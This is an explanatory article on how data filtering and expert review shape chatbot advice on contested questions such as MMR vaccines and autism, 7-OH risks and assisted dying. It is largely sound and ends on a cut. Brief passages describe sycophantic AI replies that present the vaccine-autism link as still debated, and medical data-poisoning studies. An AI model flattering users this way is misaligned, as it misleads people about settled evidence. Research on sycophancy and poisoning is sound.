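# How far data curation and expert oversight can make AI advice on contested topics reliable

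## How AI advice is made and where it can go wrong

AI advice is the guidance that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude give people who ask what to believe or do. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learned to write by processing an enormous collection of text. Many requests have an answer that anyone could look up. Harder ones concern contested questions, such as whether a state should require vaccination for school, on which informed people disagree over the evidence or over values. Other questions are publicly disputed, meaning that the evidence is strong but many people, or some officials, reject the conclusion.

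Developers have two main ways to make AI advice on contested topics reliable. In data curation, they choose, remove, weight or write the text that a model learns from or consults. In expert oversight, people with specialist knowledge write, grade, correct or approve the model's answers. The two overlap when an expert writes an answer for a model to learn from.

### How many people ask

In June 2026, 51% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, that they use AI chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults in the same survey use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information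 extremely or very helpful and 5% find it of little or no help.

Regular use is somewhat lower. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of American adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. It also found that 44% of adults have little or no confidence that they can tell whether health information from a chatbot is true. Monthly users are more confident than other adults, but a poll cannot show whether their confidence is justified.

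OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published larger, worldwide figures. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), more than 40 million people a day were asking it health questions in January, and health care accounted for over 5% of all messages. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million people a week by July. Still, YouGov found that only 8% of Americans go first to an AI tool for health advice, compared with 24% who go first to a search engine and 22% to a health professional. AI tools and search engines are becoming harder to separate, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links.

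Fewer people use chatbots for news, though the number is growing. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and reached 17% in the youngest age group. Only 1% of people call AI their main source. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news this way at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Of those who ever do, 57% say they come across inaccurate news at least sometimes.

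The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source can be trusted, which is often itself in dispute. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through to the original source. By their own account, more than half of these users don't regularly click through.

### One question, from training text to answer

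A parent in Ohio might ask a chatbot in the autumn of 2026 whether to delay a one-year-old's measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or split it into separate shots. On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order on childhood vaccines. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), recommends dividing the MMR vaccine into three single-disease shots and giving every vaccine at a separate visit. Medical bodies objected at once. Swenson and Binkley (2026), in *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines*, reported public health experts' concern that a child may catch a preventable disease while waiting for the next visit. They also noted that single measles, mumps and rubella shots for children are not currently available in the United States, so parents there cannot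 split the vaccine as recommended.

The chatbot's answer began to take shape long before August, during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the model processes a vast body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation a little more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. The model is trained to predict a parents' forum post that blames the MMR vaccine for autism in the same way as a journal article that finds no link, and each influences the model in proportion to how often the training data repeats it.

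People can intervene here by changing the collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers and data workers cleaning the raw material, filtering out harmful content, deleting duplicates and evening out the coverage of topics and sources. Developers can also give some sources more weight than others. They cannot have a pediatrician read it all. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) notes that these collections often run to trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion English words, which would take a person reading day and night more than five thousand years. Expert knowledge therefore enters pretraining mostly through rules that software applies. Many developers lack even that option, because they build on a model that another organisation has trained and released, without access to its original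 data. They can still continue the pretraining on a smaller collection that they choose.

A model that has only been pretrained is a poor adviser. Given the parent's question, it might produce three more questions, because forum pages often continue that way. Post-training teaches it to answer. In one method, called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to produce answers similar to a set of examples. A pediatrician might write an example answer about the MMR vaccine or correct one that a model drafted. Developers also use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with the better one marked. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely.

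Both methods give an expert far more influence over a model than pretraining does. The seven specialists in Islamic ethics and neighbouring fields who worked with Sencar and colleagues spent about a year producing some 2,800 example answers, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining text, to change how a model handles an entire tradition of moral reasoning. But the experts' mistakes and omissions go into the examples too, and have the same influence. Pooling preferences also discards the reasons experts disagree. If one pediatrician favours an answer that opens with a firm recommendation and another favours one that first asks what is worrying the parent, the developer has to reduce their choices to a single training signal.

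After training, the model's internal numbers stay fixed until the next round. If the training text ends in, say, late 2025, the model has no information about the August order. Retrieval fills this gap. When the parent asks the question, the system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model answers from them. A search on this topic could return the White House fact sheet, the schedule of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), or both. Which documents come up depends on people's earlier choices about which sites the system may search, how it ranks them and how much it favours recent pages, so curation continues after training.

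The last step is producing the answer. Developers can attach standing instructions to every conversation, for example to recommend a doctor's visit when a question depends on a child's medical history. They can also run software that screens a draft and blocks or changes it. In ordinary use, no human expert reads the reply before the parent does. Experts do their work in advance, on samples. OpenAI describes working with hundreds of physicians who develop realistic health scenarios and write rubrics (lists of criteria for grading answers) for them, and it had physicians test its health product before release. This oversight can reveal how a model tends to behave, but it cannot catch a bad answer given to a particular parent.

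### Five ways an answer fails

The most obvious way AI advice can go wrong is by stating something false, such as "The MMR vaccine causes autism," which decades of studies contradict. False statements are also the easiest failure to deal with, at least in principle, because a checker can compare them with the evidence.

A harmful omission is harder to spot, since every sentence in the answer may be true. For example, a reply might set out a timetable for three separate vaccination visits without saying that the child remains unprotected against some of the diseases between visits. That gap matters a good deal in 2026. Ungar (2026) reported in *Doctors say Trump's vaccine order will raise fears* that the country was in its biggest measles epidemic in more than 30 years. A reviewer has to know what belongs in the answer to notice the omission, and the parent who asked is usually the person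 least able to supply the missing information.

A model can learn every official document correctly and still present outdated guidance as current. For example, an answer in April 2026 would be wrong to present the federal vaccine schedule from January as the one in force. In January, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, moved to cut the number of diseases covered by its recommendations for all children from 17 to 11, as Scientific American reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* reports that a federal court suspended the new schedule on 16 March, the government appealed on 29 April, and an executive order on 29 May declared the assessment behind the schedule a "guiding resource" for the federal government. The August order followed. Sources also differ on the number of diseases covered before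 the cut. The White House counts 18 in the CDC's 2024 recommendations, while Scientific American gives 17.

Slant is unequal treatment of the sides in a genuinely open dispute. A slanted answer about whether schools should require vaccination might give four paragraphs to public health and one grudging line to parental choice, or the reverse. Evidence on disease bears on that question, but so does the weight a person gives to liberty, and no study can settle what that weight should be. Slant can come from tone, length or which side gets the last word, so a fact-checker may find nothing to correct in a slanted answer.

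False balance is presenting a settled matter as open, as in "Experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, so do your own research." A pediatrician's reply to the August order, published on the infectious disease news site ContagionLive (2026), cited dozens of studies involving millions of people that found no link that would support the claim. The president's suggestions to the contrary are news, and an answer may well report them, but they do not reopen the scientific question.

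Slant and false balance are hard to fix together because reducing one tends to increase the other. A developer who trains a model to give both sides of everything will get less slant on school mandates but more false balance on autism. Training it to state conclusions firmly has the opposite effect. Sencar and colleagues asked their experts to avoid both problems by representing disagreement "without treating all positions as equivalent". To follow that instruction, someone must first decide which disputes are open, and the people that decision goes against will tend to call it slanted.

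### Reliable by what standard

Advice is reliable if it meets some standard most of the time. A thermometer is reliable if its readings match the true temperature, but advice on the parent's question could be judged by several different standards.

The right answer about separate visits changed on 10 August if the standard is agreement with the federal government, but not if it is agreement with the AAP or the scientific evidence. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist whom Swenson and Binkley quote, said that the order "does not change the underlying scientific evidence". The evidence on this question is strong enough that using it as the standard is fairly easy to defend. A good answer would follow the evidence, accurately report the official position as the official position, and tell the parent that the states, which hold the authority over school requirements, may not have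 adopted it.

Where the evidence is thinner, developers usually rely on expert judgement, but experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a large set of physicians' grades of AI answers about health and found that physicians split over whether the same answer met the same criterion in more than a fifth of cases. Medicine had this problem long before chatbots. Pathologists disagree about borderline breast biopsies, and psychiatrists about who has major depression, even when they have written diagnostic criteria. Some of the disagreement over AI answers may come from vague criteria, which better wording could fix. Some of it reflects how much risk a physician will tolerate, or how a physician thinks one should talk to a frightened patient, and competent doctors can differ on those points indefinitely.

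More expertise does not produce a single correct answer to questions of value. Sencar and colleagues list three options for developers. A model can lay out the range of reasonable views, let users choose the perspective it answers from, or follow one stated framework, as theirs follows Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Each option requires a different test of success. An answer that presents five schools of thought fairly passes under the first option but may fail under the third if the framework gives more weight to one of them. An answer entirely faithful to its framework can look slanted to a reader who does not share that framework and was never told the model was following it.

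## Kinds of dispute and the choice of experts

Before developers choose text or hire experts, they have to work out what kind of dispute a question involves, because different people are qualified to judge different kinds. A pediatrician can correct an answer about what the MMR vaccine does in a child's body, but has no special authority over whether a state should require the vaccine and may not have seen last week's court ruling about it.

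Most hard questions are of four kinds: those the public disputes despite strong evidence, those the evidence doesn't settle, those people disagree on because their values differ, and those whose answers depend on the date. A developer who mistakes one kind for another can get a bad answer even with good experts. For example, the AI might treat whether vaccines cause autism as an open question, or give a confident answer where the evidence is weak.

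### One example of each kind

The public disagrees about whether vaccines cause autism. HealthDay's *New KFF poll reveals who is most likely to endorse vaccine myths* reports that 24% of American adults who have a health provider they trust think it is definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 39% of those without such a provider. A good answer gives the scientific conclusion first and then the reasons for it.

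*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), contrasts two replies to a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The bad reply mentions various theories, calls the picture complex and still debated, and asks which aspect interests the user. The good one says that the scientific consensus strongly rejects a link and that the original study was fraudulent and retracted, then offers to explain further. A reader of the bad reply would think that scientists are split, even though it never asserts that vaccines cause autism.

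The evidence has not settled the risks of 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), a compound that occurs naturally in kratom, a Southeast Asian plant. Concentrated 7-OH products have become widely available in the United States. The Cato Institute's *AI in Health Care* argues that AI systems describe 7-OH with more confidence than the research supports. One AI-written summary called it a "gas station opioid" many times more potent than morphine. According to Cato, the potency claim often comes from older animal and tissue studies, while a 2021 study found that 7-OH activates human opioid receptors differently from conventional opioids. Fatal overdoses appear to be uncommon and often also involve other substances.

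Cato is a libertarian think tank and an interested party. Its essay opposes regulators' involvement in AI answers and urges caution on policymakers who are considering bans. The essay quotes only one summary, from an unnamed AI system, so it cannot show how often chatbots overstate the case against 7-OH. The error it describes is still plausible, because repetition in the training text influences chatbots' answers. Cato also accepts that dependence, misuse and product quality are legitimate concerns. A good answer to someone with a packet of 7-OH tablets would explain which findings come from animals, say that researchers still debate the overdose risk and that it may be large, and warn about dependence and about mixing the tablets with other drugs.

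People disagree about whether a country should allow assisted dying because their values differ. Research can show who asks for it where it is legal, and why, but it cannot settle how much a dying person's wishes should count against the danger that other patients will feel pressure to die. A good answer gets the law and the medical facts right, presents each side's case in terms its own supporters would accept, and leaves the user to decide.

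The US government's vaccine recommendations for a one-year-old depend on the date. KFF reported that the court ruling suspending the January schedule also suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the government's vaccine advisory committee. A good answer includes the body that made the recommendation, the date the recommendation was checked, and any court case or order that could soon change it.

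Many questions involve more than one kind of dispute. A parent who asks "Should I follow the new schedule?" needs to know what the schedule is today, what the evidence shows about it, and perhaps how to weigh a small risk against a frightened child's distress. A good answer keeps these parts separate, so that doubt about the politics does not lead the parent to doubt the medical evidence.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

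For years the CDC's website was an obvious place to send a parent worried about autism. It stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The agency replaced that page on 19 November 2025, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines.

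The CDC wrote on its new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. It added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote saying it had done so because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee. A later version replaced this explanation with a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Funk (2026) reported in July, in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, that the updated page still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based.

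The health department told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that it was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". Susan Kressly, president of the AAP, disagreed, telling CIDRAP News that the evidence clearly shows no link. Since 1998, independent researchers in seven countries have carried out 40 high-quality studies of the question, involving 5.6 million people. The AAP's page for parents, *Vaccine Studies Examine the Evidence*, calls the CDC's additions misleading. State health officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii also rejected them, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change With False Information* (2025). Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists had no part in the change.

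In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), FactCheck.org judged the new page misleading. Yet a reviewer could check many of the page's sentences one by one and find little wrong. For example, the CDC quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. The Institute had too little research on that vaccine to judge it on its own, which is different from finding signs of harm. The CDC also concedes that reviews found no association between autism and the MMR vaccine, with a high strength of evidence.

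The CDC page misleads mainly by asking for proof that an effect is exactly zero, which no study can provide. A large study can only show that any effect is too small to detect among the people it followed. Researchers in Denmark followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism, and found no significant difference in risk between those who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) noted that the CDC left this study out of its section on MMR. The department promised its own assessment of the causes of autism. Nine months later, Kennedy had still produced no evidence linking vaccines to the disorder, Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026).

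Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the new wording on readers in a study published in *Science* in 2026. According to CIDRAP News' *Words matter*, they divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One group read the old CDC text, another read the new text, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale. Those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get recommended shots. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy-based reasoning. The effect was similar across political views.

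The experiment measured what people said they would do, so it cannot show how many later skipped a vaccine. It also does not justify hiding doubt. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) recommends stating uncertainty in proportion to the whole body of evidence. But a chatbot that faithfully summarised the new page would give its users much the same message that made Böhm's readers more wary of vaccines.

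### When official sources disagree

A developer could once have settled most vaccine questions with a rule to trust official sources, much as doctors did. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, Brown (2026) interviews John Snyder, a Massachusetts pediatrician who relied on the CDC for 30 years and sent worried families to its website. Snyder now calls the agency "a completely unreputable source of information", and some pediatricians have started writing their own guidance.

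After November 2025, the rule of trusting official sources could not produce a consistent answer. Other pages run by the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still said that vaccines were not linked to autism, according to The Laconia Daily Sun's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*. A system following the rule could therefore find support for either answer on the CDC's own website.

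Dropping the CDC altogether would go too far. One researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that most of the agency's other information on autism was accurate and helpful. Relying on the AAP instead would give a better answer on autism, but a large part of the public would see the switch as taking sides. *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports a poll in which trust in the agency fell from 80% to 48% among women and to 46% among people with a college degree, also from 80%. Among Republicans it rose slightly, from 63% to 67%. A developer still has to choose a source, and needs reasons that do not depend on which party is in office.

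There is little evidence so far on how the change affected chatbots. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested five popular ones in February 2025, nine months before the CDC rewrote its page. Two experts rated nearly half of the answers to misinformation-prone health questions as problematic, and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). These figures are only a rough baseline, because the questions also covered cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and developers have since released newer models. After the change, the physician Céline Gounder asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics, and found a mixture of right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

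Neither test can isolate the influence of the CDC's page, which would require asking the same model the same question with and without the page. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses a related design. A model first gives its own answer and then receives a conflicting claim, such as that childhood vaccines directly cause autism. The researchers attribute the claim to sources ranging from anonymous online commentary to the World Health Organization. Repeating the test with the CDC's name and wording would show how much official standing alone can change an answer.

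### How a non-expert can recognise an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed the problem of a novice who hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The novice lacks the knowledge to judge the dispute directly. Developers are in this position whenever they hire specialists in a field that nobody on their staff has mastered.

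Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: how well each expert argues and answers objections, whether other experts agree, what credentials or endorsements each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. None is foolproof. A fluent speaker can win an argument while being wrong, and a credential is only as reliable as the body that grants it. Past record is the most promising, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. For example, a novice who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still look up on the predicted day.

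Agreement among experts is easy to misuse as evidence. When a second person agrees with an expert's claim, the value of that agreement depends on the probability that they would agree if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it were false. Someone who repeats whatever the expert says would agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing, no matter how many such people agree. Someone who checks independently might agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 3. If five people check this way, independently of one another, and all agree, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 243 (3^5).

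In training data, a widely copied article can look like widespread agreement. If hundreds of websites repeat a potency figure for 7-OH that comes from the same few animal studies, the repetition adds almost nothing to the evidence. The autism studies are much closer to independent checks, since different teams studied different populations. They are not fully independent, because many compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children without random assignment, a weakness the CDC emphasizes. But for these studies to miss a real link, similar biases would have to cancel it out in study after study, across several countries.

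### Who checks the fact-checkers?

Some philosophers doubt that developers can escape the novice's position at all. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on AI and misinformation, describes a circular problem. A filter's designers can't know that it has removed misinformation unless they know that their method of picking out misinformation is reliable, and they can't know that the method is reliable unless they already know that the items it picked out are false.

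The paper also finds problems with deferring to expert consensus as a way out of the circle. Real unanimity is rare, and some experts accept a joint statement for practical reasons while keeping their objections. Consensus also changes. The philosopher Peter Vickers has identified 30 scientific facts that he thinks will never be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star, but few political questions are that simple. A filter that handles those 30 facts perfectly may still fail on disputed questions. It also needs to look for true statements that mislead. For example, the paper notes that European data show about 0.001 reported deaths for every 100 COVID-19 vaccine doses. Citing that figure could mislead people, because a death after a vaccination was not necessarily caused by it.

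The paper favors having journalists, bloggers, civic groups and other human intermediaries challenge one another, with AI as only one of many participants. That is a sensible warning against letting one system police public speech, but it gives less help to a developer whose chatbot has to give the parent some answer. Declining to say whether vaccines cause autism would not be neutral, because it would leave the parent thinking that nobody knows. The paper accepts that people can be confident about particular cases of obvious misinformation, and mainly criticizes confidence about disputed claims at scale.

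### Track records, open methods and independent convergence

The best reply to the circle is that a novice can test an expert's reliability without knowing the answer to the disputed question. Forecasters and laboratories build track records on questions that events later settle. Researchers who publish their data and methods let rivals look for mistakes. When groups with different methods, funders and loyalties reach the same conclusion, a shared bias is a less likely explanation. None of these signs of reliability is conclusive.

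The three signs agree on vaccines and autism, and they also explain why trusting the CDC by name failed. The agency earned its reputation through the work of its scientists, who, by Houry's account, had nothing to do with the new page. A developer should therefore decide whether to trust a document by checking the process that produced it, including who wrote and reviewed it, rather than by its web address. This takes more work than approving a list of websites, and someone has to repeat the check when the process changes.

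On 7-OH, the same signs do not show which side is right. If independent groups have not converged, an answer should not suggest that they have. These signs can mislead, though, because interested parties can make a question look disputed by funding or publicising a few dissenting studies. Both the CDC and Cato argue that a scientific question is less settled than people think. To tell their cases apart, an expert has to look at how much direct evidence exists and whether independent groups have tried to prove it wrong, because phrases such as "more research is needed" appear in good and bad arguments alike.

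Questions whose answers depend on the date, such as which vaccine schedule is in force, need a different check. Counting how many sources agree can do harm, because for some time after a change more web pages will show the old schedule than the new one. A legal clerk who has read the latest court order is a better guide to the current schedule than a distinguished pediatrician relying on last year's. Official sources settle this narrow question. A health agency can be wrong about what causes autism, but its recommendation is whatever it has formally issued, unless a court has suspended it. Professional bodies also revise their guidelines, so the check has to cover them.

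The reply fails for disputes over values. No later event will confirm that a country was right to allow assisted dying the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction. Agreement among ethicists may reflect careful reasoning or a similar education. Open methods still help a little, since anyone can check an ethical argument for errors, but an argument with no errors may rest on a premise that the reader rejects.

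### Moral disagreement and moral expertise

That gap underlies a wider argument about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. The political philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people can reach opposing moral conclusions without any of them being ignorant or selfish, because their different experiences lead them to weigh complicated considerations differently. If he is right, then when a model takes a side on a controversial moral question, people who disagree need some reason to accept its answer. The reason might be that the answer is probably correct, or that it came from a fair procedure in which they had a say.

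In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that the main methods of alignment give people neither good grounds to think an AI's contested moral judgements are right nor good political reasons to accept them. These methods are collecting moral judgements from large crowds, training on human feedback, and training on written principles. A crowd's majority may share a prejudice. The people who grade a model's answers usually work for its developer, and nobody elected them or the staff who write its principles.

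Two objections limit the argument. First, users are free to ignore a chatbot's advice, so it may not need the same justification as a law. This has some force, though a consistent lean in one popular chatbot could influence more people than any single human adviser. Second, many moral questions are not reasonably disputed. A developer need not find a middle position on slavery, for example. The argument therefore applies only to a limited set of controversial questions, and people disagree about which questions belong in that set.

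Experts can still improve an answer within that set. A woman might ask whether it would be wrong to help her dying father seek an assisted death. A lawyer can tell her what she risks by travelling with him. A palliative care doctor can correct the belief that the only alternative is to die in agony. A philosopher can point out that she is treating two similar choices differently and ask whether she means to. If the family is Catholic, a theologian can explain that the Church forbids assisted suicide but allows a patient to refuse treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits. Sencar and colleagues recruited their specialists in Islamic ethics for this kind of knowledge, which others trained in the tradition can check.

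None of these experts can tell her how much her father's wishes should weigh against her own conscience. For such questions, developers need reviewers who hold the competing views as well as scholars who have studied them. A scholar who rejects a position may describe its doctrines correctly but not convey why thoughtful people live by it.

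## Filtering the training data

Developers can first use experts who can tell a false claim from an open question to help filter the text that a model learns from. Experts cannot read the whole collection, but they can label thousands of documents, and a developer can train software on those labels to sort the rest. This works best on falsehoods that are easy to recognise and confined to a small part of the collection. On open questions, a filter is likely to remove text that the model needs.

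### How a filter works

Filters usually work in stages because the most accurate checks cost too much to run on every document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a typical design in *Deep Ignorance*. To keep a model from learning one specialised area of science that people could misuse, they had to find the documents about it in an enormous collection of web text.

The first screen searched every pretraining document for keywords that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A keyword search takes little enough computation to run on the whole collection. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks.

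Keywords alone flag a lot of harmless text. In a filter for the claim that vaccines cause autism, "MMR" and "autism" would flag pediatricians' rebuttals as well as documents that spread the claim. The flagged documents therefore go to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document is of the unwanted kind. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues used about 198,000 documents, with experts labelling the specialist ones and a language model labelling the general ones. The filter in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used 10,000 expert-annotated examples. Because O'Brien and colleagues' classifier read only the documents that the keywords had flagged, it needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

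The developer then chooses a threshold. If the filter removes only documents that score above 0.9, it will lose few good documents but miss many bad ones. A threshold of 0.3 has the opposite effect. The right setting depends on which mistake does more damage, and O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. In the final stage of pretraining, their keyword list alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents. Adding the classifier, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, cut that to 5.0%.

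Most developers delete the documents that score above the threshold. They can instead down-weight them, so that the training software draws them less often. A document drawn at a tenth of the usual rate has roughly a tenth of the influence. Down-weighting makes sense when the classifier is unsure, since a wrongly flagged document still contributes something.

### What removal can achieve

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. When asked about the removed subject without being shown a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as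 models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it.

This is good evidence that filtering can remove a body of knowledge that is easy to identify. The subject had its own vocabulary, and only a small share of documents covered it. But successful filtering also left the model ignorant of the subject, which is seldom what people want from an adviser. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs an answer, and a model whose training data never mentioned the claim is poorly equipped to give one.

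The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the missing information. Filtering the training data therefore cannot stop a chatbot from repeating false claims on a page its search tool finds. Preventing that requires a separate check on the documents the chatbot reads when it answers.

### Most of what a filter removes is true

Some developers now use classifiers to find false claims in training data. *InfiX-V1* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on about 13 trillion tokens, describes running a misinformation classifier over a pool of high-quality Chinese and English websites. The developers remove factually incorrect content or, where they can correct an error, have a strong model rewrite the passage. Their description of the classifier includes no error rates. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining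 filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but none for false claims.

A filter's error rates matter because false documents are usually a small minority. Suppose a collection has a million documents of equal length, 1,000 of them false, and a filter catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That would be a very good result for a misinformation classifier.

| | False | Not false | Total |
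|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Kept | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All documents | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the removed documents are false (900 of 10,890). The other 92% are good documents removed by mistake, because 1% of the 999,000 good documents is more than 90% of the 1,000 false ones. The filter still reduces false documents from 0.1% of the collection to about 0.01%, while removing 1% of the good ones.

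Real classifiers have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, chose two language models that each caught 98% of the misinformation in a set of human-labelled posts. The researchers then ran both models on 133,813 posts. One flagged 2,933 and the other 3,680, but only 1,730 posts were on both lists, about a third of all those flagged. The researchers kept only the posts that both models had flagged, a sensible way to avoid false accusations. A training filter that used the same rule would let through every false post that only one model had caught.

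Classifiers may also rely on the wrong features. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) argues that misinformation detectors are likely to use a text's emotional tone, style and topic as shortcuts. If so, a classifier could mark a mother's post about a side effect as false because it is angry and misspelled, even if she is right. It could also mark the CDC's revised page on autism as true because the page is calm and cites scientific reviews.

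The mistakes are more common in some kinds of text than in others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters for harmful text and found that all the rule-based and classifier-based ones removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. A health misinformation filter would probably make most of its mistakes on documents that resemble misinformation, such as fact-checks, patients' accounts and news reports about false claims. Losing 1% of the good documents might do little harm if the losses were spread evenly, but those 9,990 documents could include most of the rebuttals.

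### Prediction and truth

Some filtering may be unnecessary for large models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. The filters checked for English, repetition, common words and general quality. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but in models with at least 330 million parameters, unfiltered text gave the lowest loss after enough training. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents with their words shuffled at random.

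Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The best unfiltered model reached an average loss of 3.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct token, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000.

Unfiltered text has an advantage only when models are trained with a great deal of computing power. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs. Below that level, filtering still saves computation.

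Loss does not measure truthfulness, because predicting a false sentence well lowers loss as much as predicting a true one. None of the five filters checked for falsehoods, so the study cannot show whether a misinformation filter is worth having. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital.

They argue that such text is rare on the web. They matched documents by keyword to exam questions. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, none contradicted it. But examiners choose questions with agreed answers. The ratio of supporting to contradicting documents is probably much worse for vaccines and autism, and the risks of 7-OH can't be assessed this way because there is no agreed answer to compare documents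 with.

Mohri and colleagues also work out when a filter would help a model answer correctly. They assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. Let *p* be the share of that text with the right answer. Let *r* be the fraction of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

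*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

The filter in the worked example keeps 10% of the false documents and 99% of the others, so *r* is about 0.1. If 92% of the text on a question is already right, as in medical genetics, the filter raises the probability of a right answer to 99%. If only half is right, the probability rises from 50% to 91%. A filter therefore helps most where falsehoods are common, as long as it can still distinguish them from the truth there.

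The filter has no effect on the answers when *r* is 1 and makes them worse when *r* is above 1. A crude vaccine filter could have an *r* above 1, because a rebuttal usually quotes the false claim in full, while skilful misinformation may only hint at it. If the filter kept 10% of the misleading pages but only 5% of the rebuttals, the probability of a right answer would fall from a half to a third.

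### How much false text it takes

Every filter misses some false text, and a very small amount can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to a training dataset until it made up 0.001% of the tokens. They compared the resulting models with matched models trained without it. Reviewers with clinical training judged the models' writing for harm without knowing which model had produced it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) later used the same kind of matched comparison in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

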